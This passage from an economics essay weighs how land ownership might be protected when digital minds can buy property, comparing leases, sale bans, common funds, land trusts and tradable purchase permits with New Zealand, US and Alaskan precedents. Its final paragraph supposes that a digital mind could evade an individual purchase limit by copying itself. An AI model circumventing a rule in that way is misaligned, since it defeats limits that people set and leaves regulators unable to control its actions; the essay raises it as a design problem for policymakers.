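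The main economic cost of leasing is that tenants have less reason to invest near the end of the lease. A cooling system that costs 100 and saves 15 a year for 20 years is worth building. A tenant with five years left would save 75, so it won't build one unless the landlord agrees to pay for improvements. The landlord must also be able to evict a tenant that may be much more powerful. Badly designed leases can end up close to sales. New Zealand law let tenants renew leases on some Māori land forever, and from 1955 fixed the rent for 21 years at a time. At 10 percent inflation, a rent fixed for that long loses 86 percent of its value.

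A stricter option is to ban the sale of some holdings. In 1887 the US Congress began dividing reservations into individual plots that their owners could eventually sell, and it opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, when Congress ended the policy and extended restrictions on sales. The restrictions protected what was left, but owners have found it hard to get a mortgage on land that a lender can't easily seize. A ban would also forfeit the gain of 300 from selling the plot that a digital mind valued at 400 and its owner at 100, and it would have stopped Omar from selling his house to buy food. Banning only the sale of a basic share in a common fund would prevent fewer beneficial sales, since people could still sell their own land.

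Alaska has a fund of roughly this kind, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays a yearly dividend to residents, including children, so people who arrive after the oil is gone can still benefit. A land trust could do the same for heirs. Because it would own all the plots, it would take into account the 59 that the first sale costs the other owners, which a single seller ignores. But members couldn't take out their share whenever they liked, and a trust that controlled most of the land could charge so much that poorer digital minds couldn't buy any.

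A voluntary trust would also have trouble keeping its members. Banner thinks the King movement held together partly because the government was the only buyer and wouldn't raise its price, so nobody could profit much by breaking the agreement. Competition between digital minds would help individual sellers, but it would also make it harder for them to stay united, because an owner who left the trust could get a very good price.

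A limit on total purchases would leave most owners free to make their own decisions. Suppose there are 100 owners, each holding is worth 100 at the start, and each sale lowers the value of the other holdings by 0.60. With a limit of 60 sales, the remaining holdings would never be worth less than 64, so nobody would have to accept an offer of 60 out of fear that their holding would become worth less than that. To give the same protection against an offer of 80, the limit would have to be 33.

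But a limit can itself make owners rush to sell before others use up the permitted sales. The state could avoid this by giving every owner a third of a permit and letting them trade. Someone who wanted to sell for 250, and would have accepted 100, could pay two neighbours up to 75 each for their thirds, so the neighbours would be paid for staying. Owners would still lose the right to sell without paying others, and digital minds would be unable to buy some land that they valued more than its owners did.

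The limit would have to cover all digital buyers together, because a mind could evade an individual limit by copying itself. It would also need to withstand lobbying. New Zealand restricts land purchases by foreigners, but *The Humanitarian Struggle* (2026) notes that commercial pressure has led to many exceptions.
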